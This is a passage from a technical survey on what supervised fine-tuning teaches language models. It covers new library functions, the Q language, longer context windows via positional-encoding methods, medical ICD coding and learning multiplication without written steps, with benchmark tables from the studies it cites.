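The other study found that documentation can work very well. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for new and changed functions in established libraries such as pandas and SciPy by comparing each library's last release before December 2023 with a recent one. Each task is a program with missing lines and a description of what those lines should do. The description doesn't name the function. To pass, the model's code has to run without errors and call the target function the same way as a reference solution.

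For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the benchmark has 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that the model had failed in all three attempts without documentation, which partly explains its low starting score. The model may still have been able to solve the underlying problems. In 83% of tasks, it used a different function, wrote its own version or made no relevant call, any of which counts as a failure even if the code works.

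The team then varied what the prompt said about the target function:

| Information in the prompt | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2 |
| Name | 20.4 |
| Name and signature | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
| Name, signature and usage examples | 69.5 |
| All of the above | 71.4 |

A few usage examples did much better than the signature and almost as well as everything together. An example shows the function's name, its arguments and its use in a working program. Similarly, example sentences in Kalamang helped Gemini more than much longer explanations of grammar.

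The comparison slightly favours the examples, because a language model generated them and then used them to write the tasks. With fresh examples, the score on a slightly smaller set of tasks fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, still far above the 44.5% for the name and signature.

Signatures are more useful for changed functions than for new ones. For example, one function in the image-generation library diffusers gained an argument that sets the type of its output, and an example that doesn't use the argument won't reveal it. For changed functions, the score was 61.2% with examples alone and 71.4% with the signature added. For new functions, adding the signature raised the score by less than a point.

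These results help explain why Zhang and colleagues saw so little improvement from specifications. Their prompts described each function but didn't show it in use. Their tasks also combined several unfamiliar functions, while those in NovelAPIBench centre on one. Even with one target function, the score with full documentation dropped from 86.0% on easy tasks to 44.4% on hard ones, where the model had to write more of the surrounding program.

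A developer also has to find the right documentation. When a search program chose the material for the prompt, the score with full documentation fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. The search missed the target function in about a quarter of tasks, and even when it found the function, the model did worse than when it got only the relevant material. Searching was harder in the PriCoder study, where tasks need several functions. The three search methods found 19% to 23% of the functions needed for ndonnx and 4% to 10% for numba-cuda. A fine-tuned model has the practical advantage of not needing this search, even where a prompt containing exactly the right documentation would work as well.

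### Functions outside the training data

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but they tested it on functions that were not in its training data. They trained it on about 1,500 tasks covering 722 functions, then gave it 348 tasks covering 178 others. They used ordinary SFT and a variant called RAFT, in which the training prompts usually include the target function's documentation along with that of two unrelated functions. The table shows pass@1 on the held-out tasks:

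| Model | Without documentation | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3 | 71.3 |
| SFT | 2.3 | 82.8 |
| RAFT | 1.7 | 85.3 |

Fine-tuning on some functions did almost nothing for others unless the model could read about them. Similarly, in PriCoder's test across libraries, training on one library didn't help with the other. A function's name is partly arbitrary, and knowing hundreds of names doesn't tell a model what a developer called another function. ToolGen's training likewise did almost nothing for tool tokens it didn't include.

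The improvement with documentation fits the selection view quite well. Before fine-tuning, the model ignored the function described in the prompt and wrote its own version in 24 of the 348 tasks. After SFT, it did this in only one. For example, when a task required extracting authentication details from a request, the original model removed the fields by hand, while the fine-tuned model called the library function written for that purpose. A model can pick up the habit of preferring the documented function from the style of the training examples. But this habit doesn't explain all of the gain, since SFT also fixed 16 of the 37 failures where the model had used the function but made a mistake in the rest of the program.

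The two studies differ mainly in their training data. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on the functions it would need in the test. Liu and colleagues used different functions for training and testing, which shows whether a general skill carries over but prevents the models from learning the test functions during training.

A smaller experiment in NovelAPIBench used 296 functions with three tasks each, training the model on two of the tasks and testing it on the third. With the paper's usual training settings, the model solved 1.9% of the test tasks without documentation. With more passes over the data and a higher learning rate, it solved 19.5%, compared with 1.9% for a model trained with these same settings on other functions. So even two examples can teach a model something about a function that it can use in a new program.

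That is still much worse than the 65.6% the original model scored on these tasks with documentation. The fine-tuned model solved 97.4% of its training tasks, so it had mostly memorised them. PriCoder likely did better partly because it gave models more practice. Qwen's 20,000 ndonnx examples used 3.7 functions each on average, so each of the library's 179 functions appeared in about 400 examples. Models generally learn new facts slowly from fine-tuning, and two examples per function provide little repetition or variety.

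A model can also learn something about a library without being able to use it. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on the interface of a programming library. Its unusual method keeps every change to a weight so small that rounding the weights recovers the original model exactly. After this training, models picked out the correct name of a function's argument 2.7 to 3.6 times as often as chance, whereas the original model did no better than chance. But when instructed to use the library, every model with fewer than 27 billion parameters did no better than guessing. The training had helped these models recognise a right answer but not produce one. The tight limit on weight changes may partly explain this, so ordinary SFT could do better.

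The same team trained a model on eight Python libraries, one after another. Accuracy rose by about 10.7 points on each library where the model had started below 28%, but only by 2.7 points on the one where it had started at 31.1%. If training mainly brought out hidden knowledge, we might expect the largest gain on the library the model knew best. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single library, and the model may have had less left to learn there.

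### Learning to write Q

Some of the same questions arise with a whole programming language. Q is a terse language that banks use to analyse large streams of market data, and little of it is on the public web. *Technical Report* (2025), by Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how they trained Qwen2.5 models to write Q. They tested the models on 136 programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, and a solution had to give the right output when run.

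Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in four attempts. It solved 1.5% when given a short reference to the language, several example programs and feedback after each failure. After training on about 1.5 million tokens of Q code and documentation, it solved between four and nine of the 136 puzzles, depending on the settings. Supervised fine-tuning of the original model on puzzles and their solutions raised the score much more, to 46.3% in the best run.

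This is the reverse of the result for Basque, where plain text taught the model more than instructions did. However, the Basque corpus was more than 2,000 times as large, and the Q puzzles suit fine-tuning especially well. The team built the Q dataset by having a larger Qwen model translate Python solutions into Q, and kept only the puzzles that model solved. The resulting code looks like Python written in Q's notation. Programmers who use Q to query databases, its usual purpose, might prefer the model trained on plain text. The team's impression was that this model often gave better answers to general questions about Q.

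After fine-tuning on the puzzles, the plain-text version scored 37.5%, compared with 46.3% without the plain text. The team suggests that general knowledge of Q may conflict with the Python-like style of the puzzles. But the difference may be due to chance, since it is only 12 puzzles and changing the length of training alone moved the score by as many as 17.

Whether a prompt works as well as fine-tuning depends heavily on the model. The reference and examples that barely helped the small Qwen model raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 41.9% to 68.4%, with four attempts and feedback in both cases. PriCoder's tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models may get much more from the same specifications. A capable model that can work from the documentation has less need of fine-tuning, though this doesn't change what fine-tuning taught the smaller model.

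The small model's knowledge of Q was also lopsided. Before any training, it could translate 75.0% of the Q solutions into Python on its first attempt, but only 0.7% of the Python solutions into Q. Reading a solution is much easier than writing one, because the puzzles are famous and variable names such as `citations` give away what the code is for, so the 75.0% is weak evidence that the model already understood Q. The algorithms were familiar from Python, so a defender can say, as with Klingon, that the model only needed new ways to express ideas it already had. But it still had to learn Q's notation well enough to write programs that run.

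## Handling longer inputs

A long English document has the same vocabulary and grammar as a short one, so it doesn't require a model to learn many arbitrary details, as a new language, tool format or library does. Yet a model trained only on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, its context window, usually fails when given one of 8,000. A fairly short training run can fix this. The training may teach the model to read long texts, or it may just remove an obstacle to something the model could already do.

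Which is more plausible depends on what we mean by reading a long text. At a minimum, the model has to keep predicting sensible words. Finding a fact stated tens of thousands of tokens earlier is harder, and combining facts from several distant places is harder still. Success at one of these is only weak evidence of success at the others.

### Why models break down past their training length

Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier tokens. The model computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, then multiplies them to get a score. The higher the score, the more the earlier token influences the result. These scores need to reflect word order, and most current models achieve this with rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it around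 the origin. For a token at position m, pair j turns by the angle

m × θ_j, where θ_j = 10,000^(−2j/d)

Here d is the length of the vector, and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. Because both vectors turn, the score depends only on the distance s between the two tokens:

a(s) = Σ A_j cos(s θ_j + φ_j)

where A_j and φ_j depend on the content of the tokens.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, d is 128, so there are 64 pairs. The fastest completes a full turn about every six tokens, and the slowest about every 54,000. Llama 2's window is 4,096 tokens, and over that distance the slowest pair turns 27 degrees. Eighteen of the 64 pairs don't complete a turn within that window. At a distance of 16,384 tokens, the slowest pair reaches 108 degrees, an angle it never reached in training.

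Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, showed why unfamiliar angles do so much damage. They fitted a sum of this form to random scores at distances of up to 2,048 tokens. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so one score that large can outweigh all the others. This would explain why a model with a 2,048-token window, asked a question at position 3,000, can't use evidence even from position 2,900, only 100 tokens earlier.

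The usual measure of this breakdown is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On a collection of books, the original LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.20 when the input was 2,048 tokens long and over 1,000 when it was 4,096.

### Squeezing positions into the familiar range

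Chen and colleagues' solution, position interpolation, avoids unfamiliar angles by compressing the positions. To stretch a window from L to L′, it replaces position m with

m × L / L′

If the window grows from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model treats position 10,000 as position 2,500. Neighbouring tokens are now a quarter of a step apart. This spacing is also new to the model, but attention scores vary smoothly with distance, so scores between two familiar positions can't differ much from the scores at those positions. The team proved a limit on this difference that is about 600 times smaller than the known limit for scores outside the familiar range.

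When LLaMA 7B's window was extended to 8,192 tokens, compressing the positions was enough to lower perplexity from over 1,000 to 16.1. The team then trained the model on ordinary text. Perplexity fell to 7.12 after 200 steps, or about 100 million tokens, which was slightly better than the original model's at 2,048 tokens. After 1,000 steps it was 6.95. Training for 10,000 steps without compressing the positions lowered it only to 7.69.

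They also tested whether the models could find a passkey, a random five-digit number hidden in repetitive filler. After 200 steps, models with compressed positions could find it anywhere in windows of up to 32,768 tokens. Without compression, the range grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens in 10,000 steps. Models needed only two successes in ten attempts to pass, but a random guess would be right only about once in 100,000 attempts.

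Chen and colleagues noticed that the choice of training texts hardly mattered. They suggest that the model was only adapting to the new window, not acquiring new knowledge. However, with the window at 32,768 tokens, the compression lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about short passages from 76.1% to 64.7%.

One likely reason is that position interpolation slows down every pair, including the fast ones that help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treat the pairs differently according to r, the number of full turns a pair makes within the original window. If s is now the stretch factor L′/L, the new speed of pair j is

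θ′_j = (1 − γ) θ_j / s + γ θ_j

For the Llama models, γ is 0 when r is below 1, rises steadily as r goes from 1 to 32, and stays at 1 above that. In Llama 2 7B, this leaves the 21 fastest pairs unchanged, slows the 18 slowest by the full factor, and slows the other 25 by less. YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is 1.63 for a 16-fold stretch. This concentrates attention on the tokens with the highest scores.

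Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 400 steps on books cut into pieces of about 64,000 tokens, then for another 200 steps with a larger stretch factor. The model's perplexity on long mathematical documents was 2.45 with 65,536 tokens and 2.37 with 131,072, although it had never trained on pieces that long. Unfamiliar angles may not be the only positional problem, though. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports better results from combining YaRN with another change to the encoding than from using either alone.

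### The case that the ability was latent

Good perplexity shows only that a model hasn't broken down, since nearby text is enough to predict most words. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Fu, Panda and colleagues, 2024) instead used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to repeat a sentence, hidden in a long essay, about what to do in San Francisco. A version of Mistral 7B extended with YaRN scored only 57.4 at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens.

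Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 5 billion tokens in 80,000-token sequences, and it scored 88.0, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo (87.1). Most of the improvement within the 80,000-token range came in the first 500 million tokens, or about 125 weight updates. Other developers had used 400 billion tokens or more, assuming that this training had to teach the model the ability. Fu and colleagues argue that the model had mostly acquired it in pre-training. Retrieval appeared quickly even though none of their training data included retrieval tasks.

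One of their results complicates this argument. They trained a second model on the same amount of data, also in stretches of 80,000 tokens, but without increasing the share of long documents. Its loss was almost as low, but it was much worse at finding the needle. Both models had seen the same range of positions, so adapting to new positions can't fully explain the first model's success. A defender of the latent-ability view could reply that short documents joined end to end teach a model to ignore distant text, which would hide an ability it already has.

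Better evidence comes from methods that need no training at all. Jin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Maybe LongLM*, introduced Self-Extend, which keeps exact distances for the nearest w tokens. For tokens further away, it divides positions by a group size G and rounds down, so several neighbouring tokens share a position. The window grows from L to

(L − w) × G + w

With L = 4,096, w = 1,024 and G = 8, this gives 25,600 tokens. Self-Extend reduced the perplexity of the chat version of Llama 2 7B from over 1,000 to 9.3 with 16,384 tokens. A version of Mistral 7B with Self-Extend found a five-digit passkey every time in texts of up to 24,000 tokens.

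Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. With a 16,000-token window, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 34.3 on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one article. But on 2WikiMQA, a similar test, it fell from 32.8 to 30.2.

*AdaRoPE* (2026) changed only slightly more. To extend the context windows of SmolLM2-1.7B and Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, it trained just the rotation speeds and scaling factors, on as few as 100 texts, and froze the rest of the model. The models did significantly better than with YaRN on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tests that mostly involve retrieval. A few rotation speeds can't store a skill such as finding a sentence, so the frozen weights must already have contained it. However, the best results came from training a LoRA adapter as well.

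### Dropping position encoding altogether

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical approach, DroPE, in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. They argue that rotary encoding speeds up learning in pre-training but later prevents the model from handling longer texts, so they remove it after pre-training and continue training briefly at the original length. The model can still infer word order because each token attends only to earlier ones.

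They tested this first on a model with half a billion parameters, which they pre-trained on 14 billion tokens with rotary encoding and another 2 billion without. The table gives success rates on three retrieval tests, using texts twice as long as any in training:

| Method | Several keys to look up | One key among several | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
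| Position interpolation, no further training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| YaRN, no further training | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

This is strong evidence for a latent ability. No training text was longer than the original window, so the model can't have learned to use more distant text from examples and must have carried over what it had learned at shorter distances. But the model still failed more than half the time on every test.

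Larger models also improved. Llama 2 7B's average on three long-text tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1 after training on 20 billion tokens without position encoding, while YaRN without further training scored 19.1. Fu and colleagues used a quarter as many training tokens, so DroPE reduces the need for long training texts but not the amount of training.

Gelberg and colleagues also found that untrained YaRN did about as well as cutting off the text that didn't fit. Perplexity stayed steady, but the model didn't use text beyond its original window. They explain that attention heads that match tokens by meaning rely mainly on the slow pairs, and that keeping those pairs within familiar angles requires slowing them down, which shifts attention to the wrong tokens. Self-Extend's perfect passkey scores seem to conflict with this, but a lone number in repetitive filler is easy to spot, while most of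 Gelberg and colleagues' tests included other keys that the model could confuse with the right one. Their model was also much smaller.

### What long documents add

The main evidence against a purely latent ability comes from Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*. They applied Fu and colleagues' recipe to Llama-3-8B, and the resulting model got a perfect score on the needle test. But when asked to pick the ten documents most relevant to a query from a shuffled list and rank them, it scored 23.1, compared with 37.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained on about 800 billion tokens in its long-text stage.

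Gao and colleagues trained their own model, ProLong, on 40 billion tokens, half in sequences of up to 64,000 tokens and half in sequences of up to 512,000. After the first half, its ranking score at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens was 22.8. Training on another 4 billion tokens at the same length raised the score to 28.0, while using the greater length for those 4 billion instead raised it to 32.9. If training only had to unlock an ability, we would expect gains like these to end much sooner. The model also doesn't seem to have improved at reading in general. A model from a smaller run with a similar mix of data averaged 65.5 on short tasks, compared with 66.0 for the original Llama-3-8B.

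All of this was continued pre-training. For SFT, Gao and colleagues used ordinary chat conversations that averaged 1,200 tokens and never exceeded 4,100. The resulting model could answer questions about books of up to 512,000 tokens. Adding long artificial examples didn't help, and when they made up half the SFT data, the average long-text score fell from 55.7 to 43.3. On some tasks, the gains from continued pre-training appeared only after SFT. This matches the selection view, since SFT taught the model to respond to requests while the long-text ability came from earlier training. Gao and colleagues suggest that other teams found long SFT examples useful because their models hadn't had enough long-text training beforehand.

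Developers of current open models still include a separate long-text stage:

- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes stretching a window from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. The team applied YaRN only to layers that attend to the whole text, since the other layers look at a limited stretch of recent tokens and never meet long distances. Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 also adjust only those layers.
- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes going from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens with YaRN and a larger base in the rotation formula (8 million instead of 10,000), which slows the rotation. Training on long documents can weaken mathematics, coding and reasoning, so a second stage changes the data mix to restore them.
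- Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used DroPE for a model in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent, meaning that they read the text in order and so track position by themselves. It scored 85.0 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 76.9 for the same model with YaRN.

Olmo Hybrid shows that DroPE has been used beyond small experiments, but not that long texts are unnecessary. Both versions trained on 100 billion tokens from a long-document collection, so comparing them doesn't show how either would have done without those documents.

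### Finding facts and combining them

Even ProLong was poor at combining information from across a book. In one test, the model reads a recent novel and must correctly judge both of two contradictory claims about it. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. ProLong scored 28.4% on books of under 75,000 tokens and 17.0% on those of 75,000 to 127,000. GPT-4o scored 58.4% on the longer books.

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tracked retrieval and reasoning separately while Qwen2.5 trained on long texts. Retrieval improved and peaked early, while accuracy on the reasoning task, ranking two people described in the text, stayed around 10%. The paper concludes that long-text training helps retrieval but not reasoning. But guessing would have scored 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and the test may be a poor measure of whether it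 could compare two people.

*RecaLLM* (2026) offers a cleaner test. The model gets a list of keys and values and has to solve a mathematics problem to find out which key to look up. Models still solved the problem reliably, but they were much worse at looking up the value than when the prompt named the key. This happened at every length tested, so a model that can do each part separately may not be able to do both together, even in a short text.

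Some of the strongest results come from SFT on short examples. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, used BABILong, a test with questions that depend on three facts scattered through irrelevant text. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples of up to 8,000 tokens. In their own method, they gave the tokens of each short example positions drawn at random, in increasing order, from a much longer range. The model thus practised with the angles of a long text without reading one. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly:

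| Training | No irrelevant text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| None, with YaRN | 19.7 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 95.4 | 92.5 | 90.2 | 63.0 |
| LoRA with random positions | 89.5 | 93.8 | 90.2 | 83.9 |

Length wasn't the untrained model's main problem, so the jump from about 20% to about 90% is not good evidence of a new long-text ability. The untrained model did just as badly when there was no irrelevant text to search through. Ordinary training on short examples fixed most of the failure even at 64,000 tokens, twice the model's official window. Practice with unfamiliar positions made a clear difference only at 128,000 tokens.

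We also can't be sure that the untrained model lacked the ability to combine three facts, because Mehta and colleagues gave it no worked examples and had it answer without reasoning in writing first. On another test, finding the right passage in a long conversation, 60 training examples raised the score at the longest lengths from 5.6 to 68.8. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the training mostly brought out something the model could already do. On multiple-choice questions about real documents, training with random positions raised accuracy only from 33.6% to 41.2%. The model may therefore have learned how to handle particular puzzles more than how to reason over long texts in general.

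SFT on long chains of reasoning isn't reliable either. *LoongRL* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 11.8% on long-text reasoning, but a 7-billion-parameter one got 17.7% worse. The gains from the paper's own method, reinforcement learning on shorter texts, carried over to longer ones. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, with questions that require evidence from many parts of a text.

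### A weak counterexample

Longer inputs are a weaker counterexample to the selection view than Klingon or an unfamiliar programming library. Self-Extend restores coherent prediction and simple retrieval on long inputs by changing only how the model numbers its tokens, and no such change could have produced Klingon vocabulary. Position interpolation adds a single number, the stretch factor, which is very little information under any measure of latent ability in bits.

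But the ability was latent in an unusual sense. By Li and Liu's test, which measures what a model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling, Llama 2 couldn't find a passkey in a text of 16,000 tokens. No prompt would have helped, because a prompt doesn't change the rotation speeds. Testing the model only by prompting would therefore have missed an ability that editing a few lines of its code would have revealed.

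The gains in ranking documents are harder to explain as a latent ability, since they continued through tens of billions of tokens. But they came from continued pre-training, so they don't contradict the claim that a model's capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training. The three-fact puzzle is the best candidate for something SFT itself taught, since Qwen2.5 usually got it wrong even in a short text. If SFT did teach the model something there, it was mostly how to solve the puzzle, and much less how to handle longer texts.

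## Specialised procedures: medical coding and long multiplication

Hospitals record each diagnosis as a code, such as E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications. Nobody can work out the code from the name of the disease, so a medical coder has to know or look up tens of thousands of entries. Long multiplication, by contrast, is a rule that children learn in a few lessons and can then apply to numbers of any length. Researchers have used SFT to teach language models both, but the training data that works for a table of codes is very different from what works for a rule.

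### A table of 74,260 codes

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and health statistics. In its tenth revision, ICD-10, the first three characters give a category and the rest add detail. For example, E11.9 is the code for type 2 diabetes (E11) without complications (9). In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on all 74,260 codes and their official descriptions. The models were GPT-4o mini and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

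Before training, GPT-4o mini gave exactly the right code for 3.35% of the official descriptions, and every Llama model scored below 1%. After training, GPT-4o mini scored 97.48% and the Llama models almost 99%. But the researchers tested the models on the same pairs they had trained them on, so these scores measure only memorisation. The amount to memorise is still large. Picking one code out of 74,260 takes about 16 bits, so the whole table takes about 1.2 million bits, or somewhat less because related diseases have similar codes.

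The researchers also altered the descriptions in five ways and collected discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They trained GPT-4o mini and the smallest Llama model further on 10,000 examples of each alteration, and the Llama model on 10,000 discharge summaries as well. These are the percentages of exact matches for that Llama model:

| Text to code | Before training | After training on the table | After further training |
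|---|---|---|---|
| Description with its words reordered | 0.0 | 36.2 | 87.5 |
| Description with typing errors | 0.0 | 58.4 | 94.2 |
| Description with abbreviations | 0.0 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Sentence containing one diagnosis | 0.0 | 49.5 | 97.3 |
| Several conditions at once | 0.0 | 3.9 | 98.0 |
| Discharge summary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.2 |

After the first stage, the model had memorised nearly every code but often couldn't produce the right one. When the words in a description were reordered, it gave the correct code only 36.2% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model managed 78.2%, probably because it was better at recognising a familiar description in new wording, a skill from pre-training. All four models scored only 4 to 11% when given several conditions at once. The first stage had given them no practice in listing more than one code.

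Further training largely fixed these problems. For each alteration, the researchers tested the models on codes they had left out of the further training on that alteration. The models must have learned those codes mainly from the table, so they memorised new information in the first round of SFT, and the second round mostly taught them to use it.

### From descriptions to hospital notes

A discharge summary might not state a diagnosis in its official wording, and it also mentions past illnesses, suspected illnesses and test results. After training on the table alone, no Llama model got more than 0.01% of the summaries right. The largest had scored 2.36% before any fine-tuning, so memorising the table made it worse at coding summaries.

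After training on 10,000 summaries, the smallest model's first code was exactly right 69.2% of the time and in the right category 87.2% of the time. These scores are hard to interpret because all 2,211 test summaries came from admissions for circulatory disease, where a few codes probably account for many of the answers, and the only baseline was random guessing. The model may have learned which codes are common as well as how to read a summary. The researchers also didn't train a model on the summaries alone, so we don't know how much the table helped.

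Hou and colleagues examined 535 wrong codes from 200 summaries. In 42% of cases, nothing in the text supported the code, as with a code for tobacco dependence when the summary didn't mention smoking. In another 38%, the text mentioned symptoms but lacked the measurements needed for a firm diagnosis. A further 12% broke a coding rule, for example by giving separate codes for high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, which have a combined code. In the remaining 8%, the model misread the context. It coded "history of cervical cancer" as a current cancer, although the summary said there was no sign of recurrence.

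Most of the errors concern judging whether the evidence is good enough to assign a code, and none of these categories is a failure to remember what a code means. The table contains no examples of that judgement, and the model learned only part of it from 10,000 summaries.

### Learning codes that carry over to real text

*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a memorised table is useful for real text. The researchers trained eight open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on more than 500,000 questions and answers built from public German catalogues. They then tested the models on 2,024 short tumour diagnoses from a hospital in Mainz. Exact accuracy ranged from 1.4% to 24% before training and from 41% to 58% afterwards. Only about a tenth of the test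 descriptions also appeared in the training data, so the models can't have improved this much just by recalling whole descriptions.

The catalogue has about 17 descriptions for each tumour code, whereas Hou and colleagues' table had one. Training on several wordings of each code probably made it easier for the model to recognise the code in a doctor's own words. The test was also much easier than coding a full discharge summary.

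Before training, the models could already identify many of the broad categories. They got the first three characters of the code right in 31% to 74% of cases, compared with 73% to 83% afterwards, so training improved the detail more than the broad category. No model could have got every code right, because some diagnoses were incomplete. For example, a "renal tumour of the right kidney" has one code if it is malignant, another if it is benign and a third if doctors are unsure, but the description doesn't specify which applies.

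Letting Qwen3 reason at length before it answered generally gave worse results than fine-tuning and took over 100 times as long. The worse results are unsurprising, because the table of codes is largely arbitrary and reasoning can't reveal a code that the model doesn't know.

Better prompts didn't help much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tried prompts with worked examples and instructions to reason first on two small Qwen models. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are right) with recall (the share of the right codes that the model finds). On discharge summaries with the full set of codes, the best prompt reached an F1 of only 5.7 out of 100. Its precision was 22.9% and its recall 3.2%, so the model could produce some correct codes but listed very few of them. Wang and colleagues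 found that SFT produced the largest improvement. Some of that improvement may have come from the model learning to list more codes, rather than learning the codes themselves.

Their comparison also included older systems that score every code in a fixed list. The best of these had an F1 of 59.7 when the researchers pooled all the codes, but only 28.3 when they averaged over codes, which gives rare codes the same weight as common ones. Learning common codes evidently does little to help a system assign rare ones. Hou and colleagues didn't specifically test truly rare codes.

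Hou and colleagues' models had memorised the whole catalogue and still failed on discharge summaries, so they needed examples of coding as well as the codes. This weakens a possible defence of the selection view, also used for Kalamang, that the model could already do the task and only lacked reference material. A developer could supply that material by letting the model search the catalogue instead of memorising it.

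### Why the middle digits are hard

Multiplication has no table to memorise beyond the products of single digits. To multiply 347 by 286, we can work out the answer one digit at a time, starting from the right:

| Digit of the answer | Products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
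| Hundreds | 7×2 + 4×8 + 3×6 | 64 | 8 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 3×8 | 32 | 7 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3×2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The answer is 99,242. If a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, the total for digit k is

t_k = Σ a_i b_j + r_{k−1}

where the sum runs over all pairs with i + j = k, and r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous digit. The digit written is the remainder when t_k is divided by 10, and the new carry r_k is t_k / 10 rounded down.

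The hundreds digit depends on three products and a carry that depends on three more. If we change 347 to 348, the answer becomes 99,528, and its hundreds digit changes from 2 to 5. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen products. The digits at the ends are easier, because the last depends on a single product and we can often estimate the first from the leading digits of the two numbers.

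A person doing long multiplication writes down the partial products and carries, so each step is simple. A model that has to give the answer immediately must compute and keep track of them all in its internal state.

### Removing the written steps

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught models to skip the written steps by first training them to write those steps out. For 12 × 34, the model starts by writing the two partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. (It writes each number backwards, so that the units come first.) The researchers then delete the beginning of the written working from the training examples and continue training, a few tokens at a time, until only the answer remains. At each stage, the loss for one example is

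L = − log p(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

where x is the problem, y the answer, z_1 to z_m the tokens of the working, and s the number of tokens deleted so far. Once s reaches m, this is the same loss as in ordinary training on questions and answers. The difference is that the model now starts from weights that can already multiply with almost no written working.

Deng and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old pre-trained model with only 117 million parameters. They used 808,000 training examples for each length of number. These are the percentages of exactly right answers on held-out problems:

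| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Written steps, kept in the output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

The model can't have memorised the answers, because the training set covered at most 1% of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and practically none of the nine-digit pairs. The model solved nine-digit problems about 11 times as fast when it didn't write out its steps.

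The method is fragile, however. Training worked when the researchers removed eight tokens of working per pass through the data, but failed when they removed sixteen. On nine-digit numbers, one of two runs that differed only in random seed succeeded and the other failed. On eleven-digit numbers, the model still needed some of the working. On school mathematics word problems, Mistral 7B scored 51% with gradual removal, compared with 38% when trained on answers only and 68% with written steps.

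### What the failed models lacked

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared the internals of a model that learned to multiply with those of one that failed. Both models had two layers with four attention heads each, and both trained on the same 80,800 four-digit problems. The model that saw only answers got about 1% exactly right, while the one trained with written steps that the researchers gradually removed got 100%. A twelve-layer model trained on answers alone also got about 1%.

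Bai and colleagues call the failed method standard fine-tuning, but they trained all these models from scratch. The 29% that Deng and colleagues' model reached on four-digit numbers may therefore be due to its pre-training, or to having ten times as many examples.

Despite the 1% accuracy, about 81% of the failed model's individual digits were right. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. When the researchers changed one digit of the problem, the successful model's middle digits changed as they should have, but the failed model's didn't. The researchers could also read the total t_k much more accurately from the successful model's internal state than from the failed model's.

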